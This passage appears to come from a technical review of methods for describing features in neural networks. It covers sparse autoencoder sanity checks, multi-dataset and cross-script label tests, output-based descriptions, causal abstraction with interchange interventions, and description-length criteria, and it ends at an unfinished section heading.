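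Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. The random baselines scored 0.87 on auto-interpretation, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. These scores come from single runs, and the baselines still learned something, so the result doesn't show that training the autoencoder is useless.

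In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic setting, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these directions, yet accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong directions. If a latent's direction depends partly on the autoencoder's random initialisation, an accurate description of when the latent fires may not correspond to any distinction the network uses.

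### One neuron on several datasets

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that a description most needs to distinguish the intended property from alternatives. Researchers found before sparse autoencoders became popular that test inputs from a single source often can't make this distinction.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They looked at the ten sentences in a dataset that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a collection of questions on the website Quora included several about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had seen only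 one of the three lists could have written a confident description of the neuron.

This wasn't unique to neuron 221. Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. But they also agreed that there was a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, so the patterns weren't evidence that the neurons were special.

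Part of the explanation is geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest in any given direction will often be close neighbours that resemble one another. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences in a different dataset are in another neighbourhood and share a different pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a second cause: looking only at the top sentences amounts to measuring recall. A description could fit all ten and also fit thousands of sentences on which the neuron is inactive.

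### Choosing inputs on purpose

Random samples may contain few or no inputs on which two rival descriptions disagree, so it is more efficient to search for such inputs deliberately. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a language model to write two kinds of counterexample to a proposed description. Some are texts that don't match the description but might still activate the feature. The others are paraphrases of texts that activated the feature, written to match the description but possibly not activate the feature.

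Both kinds are necessary. If someone tests "dog" on the pet unit using only new pictures of dogs, the unit will fire on every one and "dog" will look perfect, because the test includes none of the cats that would show it to be too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues warn about this bias in methods that generate test inputs from the description. They suggest combining such tests with others that start from the inputs on which the feature fires.

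### The same sentences in two alphabets

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether labels about content hold when the content stays the same but the language, script or wording changes. Serbian is well suited to this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without losing information. A feature for political leaders should respond equally to both versions of a sentence.

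Karne took 300 sentences from a set of professional translations, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added paraphrases that native speakers checked. The model was Gemma-3-27B, from Google, with a ready-made sparse autoencoder at each layer. Karne selected latents that fired on both the English original of a sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, then removed those whose labels concerned language or style. The labels came from Neuronpedia, where Claude Sonnet had written them. The test was whether each latent also fired on the other versions of the same sentence. These are the percentages of cases in which it didn't:

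| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, averaging over the two Serbian alphabets. They also missed Cyrillic Serbian 1.35 times as often as Latin Serbian, although the sentences were the same word for word. One latent, labelled "political leaders", fired on three versions of a sentence about a leader named Hu but not on the Cyrillic Serbian one. Labels written by Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results, so the choice of labelling model doesn't seem to explain these differences.

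The comparison with English and Russian probably exaggerates the gap, because the latents had to fire in those two languages to be included. The comparison between the Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. Karne also measured activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent that fired earlier and then stopped would count as a miss. The misses don't mean the latents are unaffected by meaning, since the sets of active latents for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase overlapped by 0.39 on average (the number active on both divided by the number active on at least one), compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

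The result is a clear success for choosing between descriptions. Karne's sentences separated "political leaders" from "political leaders, except in Cyrillic Serbian". Testing in English could not have done this, because the two descriptions agree on every English text.

### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, by Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, describes some more surprising failures. They examined latents of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 latents per layer. One latent in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee". It fired on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", apparently because both contain the token "coff". Steering supported this explanation. When given the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally wrote about a coffin. When the latent was strongly suppressed,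 the model avoided that word and used others such as "casket".

Another latent was supposed to represent drinks, particularly wine and coffee. It didn't fire on "coffee" by itself, but fired after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. A better description might be "things that people drink", or perhaps "words that follow 'cup of' or 'drank'". A sentence about drinking poison separates these from the original label much better than ordinary text about cafés and restaurants would.

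Three latents in different layers all had the label "references to coffee", but they fired on different parts of a text about coffee and had different effects when used for steering. In layer 18, five latents had slightly different labels involving coffee. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each label and expected the matching latent to respond most strongly to its own list. By their normalised measure, this happened for only two of the five lists, so the differences between the labels were mostly useless for predicting which latent would fire.

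The threshold for "firing" can change which description fits. One latent had a label about climate change but was active on more than 96 per cent of tokens. If any activation above zero counts as firing, "almost any text" is a far better description. The climate change label may still be reasonable for the latent's strongest activations, which auto-interpretation often relies on.

Other labels passed the tests. One of the coffee latents in layer 18 fired on words related to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. The failures show that a few well-chosen inputs can reveal errors in a label that looks sensible, but we can't estimate from them how common bad labels are, because the researchers chose their examples by hand.

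### Part of the content, or a mistake?

A new input can show that two descriptions have different extensions, but we must also interpret the result to decide which description is right. The disjunction problem arises again here, because if the pet unit fires on a hamster, its content may include hamsters, or the firing may be a mistake.

The scores always count a mistaken firing as part of the feature's content. Suppose a latent fires on 90 passages about coffee, 10 about coffins, and nothing else. If "coffee" covers only the 90 and "coffee or coffins" covers exactly the 100, their IoUs are 0.9 and 1. The highest score goes to a description that covers exactly the inputs on which the feature fires, including any on which it fires by mistake. This is appropriate if a description is only meant to predict activations. But if it is meant to give the feature's content, using this score assumes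 that the feature never fires by mistake.

In some cases one interpretation seems better. "The token 'coff'" explains the responses to both coffee and coffins without assuming any errors. The latent for political leaders is harder to interpret, because the network may simply be worse at reading Cyrillic Serbian. Karne points out that the misses increase as the estimated amount of training text falls, from English, the most common, to Cyrillic Serbian, the rarest. This pattern could reflect a latent that represents political leaders but sometimes fails to recognise them. However, the activations alone don't justify treating the misses as failures, since they fit the narrower description equally well. Running more Cyrillic sentences would give a more precise miss rate, but any rate would be compatible with treating the misses either as errors or as part of what the latent represents.

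## Do a feature's effects inside the model settle the matter?

Activations show which inputs trigger a feature, but not how the feature affects later layers and the model's output. One proposal is that what a feature represents depends on these effects as well as on its triggers. Descriptions that fit the same inputs could then differ in how well they fit the effects.

Under the definition in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), an image classifier has learned about whiskers only if it represents pictures with whiskers in a common way and this representation influences its output. A network can meet the first condition without the second, in which case Walker and colleagues call the characteristic spurious. For example, if every weight in the next layer is zero, the information about whiskers goes no further, although a researcher could still read it off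 the earlier layer.

Suppose the pet unit belongs to a captioning model, and raising its activation makes the words "leash", "vet" and "owner" more likely. That would be some evidence for "pets" over "dogs or cats", while a rise in "fur", "paws" and "tail" would favor "dogs or cats". Effects can also help show whether a firing is a mistake. Suppressing the coffee latent steered the model away from the word "coffin", so the latent's response to coffins seems to have some function in the model.

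### Descriptions based on outputs

Auto-interpretation usually produces an input-based description, which identifies what the passages that activate a feature have in common. An output-based description instead identifies what the feature makes the model more likely to generate. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of producing output-based descriptions.

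The cheaper way uses the model's last step. A language model multiplies its final vector of activations by a large matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The higher the score, the more probable the token. A feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ has the same length as that final vector, so a researcher can put the direction itself through this step:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

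LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model applies just before the matrix. The largest entries of $\mathbf{w}$ belong to the tokens that the direction promotes most, and the smallest to those it suppresses most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write a description from the top and bottom 50 tokens. The calculation leaves out the effects of the layers between the feature and the output, which may be why these descriptions captured effects less well for features in early layers.

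The other way is an experiment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on 32 random passages and recorded the score of every token at every position. They then fixed the feature's activation at a high value, ran the passages again, and averaged the change in each token's score. The description came from the tokens that changed most. Because the model runs with the feature raised, this method includes the effects of later layers.

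They applied both methods, along with the usual input-based one, to about 12,000 features. These were latents from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and neurons from a version of Llama-3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. They then tested each description in two ways.

In the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the model containing the feature continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature raised to four strengths. It did the same with two other randomly chosen features. A judge model then read the description and chose which of the three sets of texts best matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

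Input-based descriptions generally did better on the input test and output-based ones on the output test, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30 points. This is unsurprising, since each kind of description came from the kind of evidence that its test examines. The more interesting result is that combining all three methods beat each single method on both tests. For Gemma-2 the gain was 6 to 10 points over the best single method. So knowing a feature's effects helped to predict its triggers. (There was one exception. An elaborate input-based pipeline for the Llama neurons, which wrote several drafts and kept the best, stayed slightly ahead on the input test.)

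Neither test can distinguish between similar descriptions. "Dogs" would pass the input test for the pet unit, because sentences about dogs activate the unit more than neutral sentences do. It could also pass the output test, because the competing texts come from random features, most of which will have nothing to do with animals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the output test as fairly noisy. Both output-based methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may work poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as those that track a token's position.

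Researchers already knew that what activates a neuron can differ from what the neuron affects. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that neurons described by OpenAI's pipeline lacked causal influence on the concepts named in their descriptions. A description could therefore predict a neuron's activations and still be a poor guide to the effects of changing them.

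Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that illustrates the opposite problem. When active, it makes the model write words connected with reputation, but its triggers have no simple description. They call this an output feature. To score descriptions of such features, they measured how much more probable a description $\mathbf{z}$ becomes, in the eyes of a scoring model, after it reads text written under the intervention:

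$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid \text{text with the intervention}) - \log p(\mathbf{z}\mid \text{text without it})\big]$$

A very strong intervention can make the model repeat itself, which is easy to describe, so scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measured strength by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities. In the one layer they examined, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with scores from fuzzing, the test based on marked tokens. Features whose triggers are hard to describe may therefore have effects that are easier to describe, though a slight correlation in one layer is weak evidence for a general pattern.

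### When triggers and effects disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 latents by hand, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 latents. For 23, they covered different aspects and together gave a fuller description. For another 23, the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one. For the remaining 13, the two had no clear relation.

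One could say that a feature has two contents if its triggers support one description and its effects support another. Smoke triggers a smoke alarm, and the alarm makes people leave the building. "There is smoke" and "leave" are both reasonable accounts of what the alarm signals, and nobody needs to choose between them. On this view, the question of what a feature represents is incomplete until someone specifies whether they mean its triggers or its effects.

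In other cases a single compound content seems better. One feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine these into the concept of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The combination explains why the triggers and effects go together, since a figurative "war" is likely to come next in text about commercial rivalry. Paulo and colleagues observe something similar about the reputation latent, which fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so such compound descriptions may often be available.

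A feature's input-based and output-based descriptions don't always agree. One latent had an input-based description about notable places, organisations and events, and an output-based one about self-reflection and purpose. Joining these with "and" would cover both sets of data without explaining either. Perhaps one of the descriptions is bad, or the direction mixes unrelated things. Until someone finds out, the choice between them depends on whether the label is for detecting something in the input or for steering the output.

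This evidence may not tell us whether the feature represents "pets" or "dogs or cats". A list of promoted tokens is finite, so both descriptions can fit it, just as they both fit the six pictures. They would both fit a list containing "leash", "kennel" and "litter", for example. "Hamster" would favour "pets", but so would a picture of a hamster. To get a different kind of evidence, we have to look at how the feature takes part in the computation.

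### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network computes its answers the same way as a simpler algorithm. A mapping assigns each of the algorithm's named intermediate variables to part of the network. If the mapping is right, changing that part of the network should have the same effect as changing the variable. The variable's name then serves as a description of the part.

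Take XOR, the function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1. Here are two algorithms for it:

| | First step, $u$ | First step, $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | $a$ or $b$ | not ($a$ and $b$) | $u$ and $v$ |
| Algorithm B | $a$ and not $b$ | $b$ and not $a$ | $u$ or $v$ |

They give the same output on all four possible inputs, so comparing outputs can't show which of them a network uses, but an interchange intervention can. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and saves the activations of the neurons assigned to $u$. The experimenter then runs the network on another input, the base, replacing those neurons' activations with the saved ones.

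Suppose the source is (1, 1) and the base is (0, 0). Under algorithm A, $u$ is 1 (from the source) and $v$ is 1 (from the base), so the output is 1. Under algorithm B, $u$ and $v$ are both 0, so the output is 0. If both algorithms assign $u$ to the same neurons, the network's output counts against at least one of them. The test can separate the algorithms even though XOR is 0 on both the source and the base.

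Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{network}(b_i;\,u\leftarrow s_i)=\text{algorithm}(b_i;\,u\leftarrow s_i)\big]$$

Here $b_i$ is a base, $s_i$ is a source, and $u\leftarrow s_i$ means that $u$ takes its value on the source. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 1 is a much stricter standard than a good score for predicting activations, so one might expect only one algorithm to meet it.

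### Thousands of explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation on networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their main example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR.

They first looked for circuits, which are subnetworks that connect the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and called it perfect if it computed XOR without error. They found 85 perfect circuits.

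Next they looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. An interpretation is consistent if translating a neuron's activation into 0 or 1 always gives the same result as translating the activations of the neurons that feed it and then applying the gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.9 when one of them is 1, and 1.8 when both are 1. If activations above 0.5 count as 1, the neuron is an OR gate. If only activations above 1.3 count as 1, it is an AND gate. Both interpretations are consistent, and each affects which gates can come next.

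The perfect circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of 535.8 each. Méloux and colleagues had ruled out swapping the labels 0 and 1, so the total doesn't include the familiar exchange of AND for OR. It is also an undercount, because they didn't consider gates spread over several neurons.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an IIA of 1. After they removed mappings already covered by a broader one, 159 perfect mappings remained, including some for each algorithm. Both algorithms can match perfectly because they can be mapped to different neurons, or to the same neurons with the activations translated into 0s and 1s differently.

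As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect mapping.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates in parallel. The number of explanations per network fell significantly up to four gates, then levelled off. The researchers had expected the fall because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each. This could matter for large language models, which perform a huge number of tasks, but an experiment with at most six logic gates is too small to extrapolate from.

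The counts overstate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network could contain two redundant parts that each compute XOR, and then both explanations would be true. A perfect circuit also shows only that a subnetwork could do the task alone, not that the intact network relies on it.

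The hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit are more troubling for anyone who wants to describe features, but some of the conflict may come from the vocabulary. The activation of the neuron with values 0.1, 0.9 and 1.8 roughly tracks the number of inputs that are 1, and "OR" and "AND" are both crude descriptions of that. A researcher who could use the word "count" wouldn't have to choose between them. The experiments weren't designed to show whether a richer vocabulary would remove most of the rival interpretations or just add more.

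A network with six hidden neurons is also far smaller than a language model. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network on somewhat more realistic data, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The last few layers, which were small enough to search, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could disappear in larger models, but think that anyone who expects this should explain why.

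They suggest stricter standards as one possible remedy. Full causal abstraction requires an explanation to account for every part of the network's state, whereas IIA covers only the parts that the mapping uses. An explanation would then need a causal reason for each neuron it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation. Some researchers would reply that several explanations are fine as long as they are useful.

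### Any algorithm fits if the mapping is free enough

In the XOR experiments, each variable corresponded to particular neurons. But a network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often change coordinates before they intervene. An alignment map $\phi$ turns a layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ into new coordinates $\phi(\mathbf{h})$, with each variable assigned its own coordinates. The experimenter replaces one variable's coordinates with those from a source input, applies the inverse map $\phi^{-1}$ to get back to ordinary activations, and lets the network continue. Most studies use a linear map that rotates or reflects the space of activations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the map can be non-linear.

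They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, with perfect agreement under every interchange intervention. The proof relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
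- For every layer and every possible answer, some activations of that layer lead to that answer.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable for real models, though some networks violate the assumptions about information and answers.

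The proof constructs the alignment map layer by layer. There are only countably many inputs, so a layer can be in only countably many states, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The map can therefore ensure that no two states share a value on any coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the state, and a lookup table can translate its value into the value the algorithm's variable should have.

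An interchange intervention mixes coordinates from different states, which can produce combinations that no single input would produce. Each combination still determines the answer that the algorithm would give. The inverse map sends the combination to activations from which the rest of the network produces that answer. The assumption about answers guarantees uncountably many such activations, so every new combination can have its own.

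The alignment map therefore already contains the algorithm's answers. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on a small network that received four vectors and had to determine whether the first pair matched if and only if the second pair did. One candidate algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Its IIA fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps, so the apparent evidence about where the network keeps this information depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps achieved an IIA above 80 per cent even on networks with random parameters. A different algorithm, which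 copies the first vector before computing the answer, stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

The next experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, although only the two larger models ever learned the task. The alignment was perfect when the parameters were random. A model that can't do a task doesn't implement an algorithm for it, so in these cases the map must have supplied what the model lacked.

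### What justifies a restriction?

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only after full training, and the score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Some models therefore fail the test, which makes it informative to claim that a model implements the algorithm. However, Sutter and colleagues say that they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument for linear maps. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps too may have learned part of the task.

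One justification for using linear maps is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations. If this is true, linear maps are suited to finding that information. But Sutter and colleagues point to studies in which language models represented the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Linear maps are also a poor way to test the hypothesis if the test already assumes it.

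A better justification for limiting the mapping comes from how networks read their own activations. Walker and colleagues note that a neuron in a standard ReLU network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and is inactive when the total is below zero. It can therefore be active for one group of inputs and inactive for another only if a flat boundary separates the two groups. On this argument, a mapping should be no more powerful than the part of the network that reads the information. This rules out the lookup tables in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which compute far more than any single layer does.

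By this standard, though, strictly linear maps are too weak. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with two properties stored in one dimension. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each equal 1 with a small probability $p$, independently, and 0 otherwise, and let the network store only their difference, $h=f_1-f_2$. Two ReLU neurons can recover them as $\max(0,h)$ and $\max(0,-h)$, with an error only when both properties are present. The share of each property's variance that they recover is

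$$R^2 = 1-\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is about 0.99 when $p=0.01$. The best linear readout never gets above 0.5, however rare the properties are. A linear alignment map also couldn't give $f_1$ and $f_2$ separate coordinates, because there is only one dimension. It would miss two properties that the very next layer could read almost perfectly.

Another possible restriction is to require maps to work on new data, which is sensible and needs no assumption about linearity. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing on the sentences about giving, IIA was low, so the learned map hadn't captured anything general about the order of names. But in their other experiments the nonlinear maps did work on held-out data, so the requirement doesn't exclude every suspicious alignment.

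Any of these restrictions could make a match informative without making it unique. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of neurons without first changing coordinates, and still found 159 perfect mappings in one small network.

### Which evidence supports which claim?

Much of the disagreement about causal evidence comes from using it for claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

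| Level | What the claim requires |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature's value from the activations better than a predictor that ignores them |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the value to within a stated error |
| L3, identification | Researchers recover the feature's direction itself, apart from its order in the list, sign and scale |
| L4, functional substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour |
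| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions and changes that nobody fitted it to |

A higher level doesn't always imply the lower ones. A reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour even if it uses the wrong directions, which would satisfy L4 without L3. The two properties stored in one dimension satisfy L2 for ReLU decoders but not for linear ones, so even a claim about accessibility is incomplete without a specified decoder.

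The perfect circuits that Méloux and colleagues found are closest to L4, since each can replace the whole network on the task. The output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues goes some way towards L5 because it raises a feature and checks the resulting text, but it doesn't check the pathway. Sutter and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing part of a model's activations altered its behaviour by switching on a parallel route rather than by controlling the intended feature. Other researchers have replied that whether this is a real failure depends on the definition of causality.

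A high IIA does not by itself establish L6, even though it is based on the results of interventions. When researchers train the alignment map on interventions of the same kind, the score partly measures how well the map fits them. The sentences with new names were a better test of L6, and the learned map failed it.

All six levels concern a feature's value, direction or role, and none directly concerns the words used to describe it. L6 is the most useful for choosing between descriptions, because it covers what happens inside the network as well as the output. To choose between "triangular" and "three-sided" for a unit, an experimenter could switch off the neurons that respond to corners. If the unit then stops responding to triangles, and switching off the neurons that respond to edges has no such effect, "triangular" is the better description. It is much harder to think of an intervention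 that would distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit parts", because a classifier that recognises rabbits by their ears and fur would go through the same steps under either description.

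## Should the simplest description be preferred?

Several descriptions sometimes fit a feature's activations and effects equally well, even after testing. When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, and researchers could choose a feature's canonical description the same way. They would need a measure of simplicity, and the usual one is description length, the number of bits required to state a description and the corrections it needs to reproduce the data.

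### Counting the bits

Suppose two people have the same 1,000 inputs, and one wants to tell the other exactly which of them make a feature fire. The sender can state a description and then list the inputs on which it is wrong. The total length of the message is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{description}) + L(\text{data}\mid\text{description}),$$

where the second term is the length of the list. Information theorists call this a two-part code. Choosing the description with the shortest total is the minimum description length principle, or MDL.

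Here is an invented example. Since 1,000 is close to $2^{10}$, it takes about 10 bits to identify one input. A 20-bit description with five exceptions therefore costs about $20+50=70$ bits, and a 45-bit description with one exception costs about $45+10=55$. The longer description wins, because its 25 extra bits save 40 bits of exceptions. (A code that ignores the order of the exceptions would save about 7 bits on the list of five, which doesn't change the winner.)

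Unlike the scores based on activations, this method can leave some firings out of the description. Suppose a latent fires on 90 passages about coffee and 10 about coffins. Listing the 10 as exceptions to "coffee" would take about 100 bits, while adding "or coffins" might take 20, so the longer label gives the shorter total description. If the sample had only one coffin passage, listing it would take 10 bits, and "coffee" would be preferred. The latent is the same in both cases, so the preferred label depends on how many coffin passages are in the sample. The method can show when an exception is worth including in the label, but not whether the firing was a mistake.

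If two descriptions apply to exactly the same inputs, they have the same exceptions, so the second term is equal and the shorter description is preferred. "Pets" and "dogs or cats" both fit the six pictures perfectly, but "pets" is shorter. When two descriptions differ in accuracy, the number of bits needed to encode the exceptions grows with the sample until a few bits of wording hardly matter. Between equivalent descriptions, though, the length of the wording determines the choice at every sample size, so the result depends heavily on how we measure that length.

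### Describing a whole dictionary

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply description length to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend, accurate to within some tolerance. The sender transmits the learned directions once and then, for each token, the activations of the latents. If $L_0$ latents are active out of $F$ in the dictionary, and each activation takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

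$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 F).$$

Identifying an active latent takes $\log_2 F$ bits, and specifying its activation takes another $B$ bits. Keeping the same accuracy with fewer active latents usually requires a larger dictionary, which increases the number of bits needed to identify each one. So the autoencoder with the shortest description is sparse, but not as sparse as possible.

For example, a published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. At 7 bits per activation, sending these takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 neuron values directly. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. The formula gives about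 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405. The comparison also favours the published autoencoder because it accounts for only 93 per cent of the variance, while the alternatives lose nothing.

They then trained autoencoders on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same reconstruction error. In narrow dictionaries with many active latents, the latents looked like small fragments or points. In very wide, sparse dictionaries, they looked like whole digits copied from the data. The total description length was shortest in between, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, although the researchers judged the latents by eye, and handwritten digits have unusually obvious parts.

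Ayonrinde and colleagues also describe two cases that show when sparsity and description length favour different dictionaries. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present on 10 per cent of inputs, independently. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or three latents, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both". The three-latent version is always sparser because it never activates two latents at once. It averages 0.19 active latents per input, compared with 0.20 for the two-latent version. But specifying which latents are active takes about 0.95 bits per input with three latents and 0.94 with two, so the two-latent description is slightly shorter. If A and B instead occur together on 9 per cent of inputs, the three-latent version needs only 0.60 bits, which makes its description much shorter than the two-latent one.

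In the other case, one category contains another, as animals contain birds. Separate latents for birds and for all other animals are sparser, since only one is active at a time. But it takes fewer bits to send whether an animal is present and then, if one is, whether it is a bird. If 20 per cent of inputs show animals and half of those are birds, this takes about 0.92 bits per input, compared with 0.94 for separate latents.

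So the measure of simplicity can affect which latents there are to describe. One dictionary contains a latent for animals, and another contains a latent for animals other than birds. However, the bits in these calculations encode activations, not words, so a pet latent takes the same number of bits whether someone labels it "pets" or "dogs or cats".

### The choosing problem

Even with a fixed dictionary, the same activations can have several explanations. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $\mathbf{d}_1$, $\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_3=\mathbf{d}_2-\mathbf{d}_1$. Then

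$$\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2 \;=\; 2\,\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_3.$$

The choosing problem arises here because both sides are the same vector and each uses two latents, so we can't choose between them by accuracy or sparsity. If the labels for $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ are "formal" and "French", the left side explains the activations as formal French. A perfect label for $\mathbf{d}_3$ would be something like "French, minus formality", which would give the right side the same meaning. But if auto-interpretation has labelled $\mathbf{d}_3$ "slang", the right side explains the same activations as very formal slang.

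In practice, people use the activations that the autoencoder's encoder computes, but a different encoder trained for the same directions might compute different ones. The activity penalty in the standard training objective is also never lower for the right side. Researchers use that penalty partly because it is easier to optimise than a count of active latents, which is a weak reason to use it to decide what the activations mean.

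Description length offers a different tie-breaker, since common values take fewer bits to send. If the first latent has the value 1 in half the cases where it is active and the value 2 in a sixteenth of them, sending a 1 takes 1 bit and sending a 2 takes 4. The left side is therefore preferred unless $\mathbf{d}_3$ takes at least 3 fewer bits to send than $\mathbf{d}_2$. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists such ties among three problems that switching from sparsity to description length solved for autoencoders, along with unwanted splitting of features and the choice of dictionary size. "Solved" may be too strong, because the frequencies come from a particular body of text, and the preferred explanation of the same activations could change with the text.

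Besides being short, an explanation must satisfy what Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity. This means the explanation of several latents active together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations, as "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to a big blue bouncy ball. Otherwise even a very short code could be useless as an explanation, because a reader would have to learn how every combination of latents behaves.

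### Is simplicity a sign of truth?

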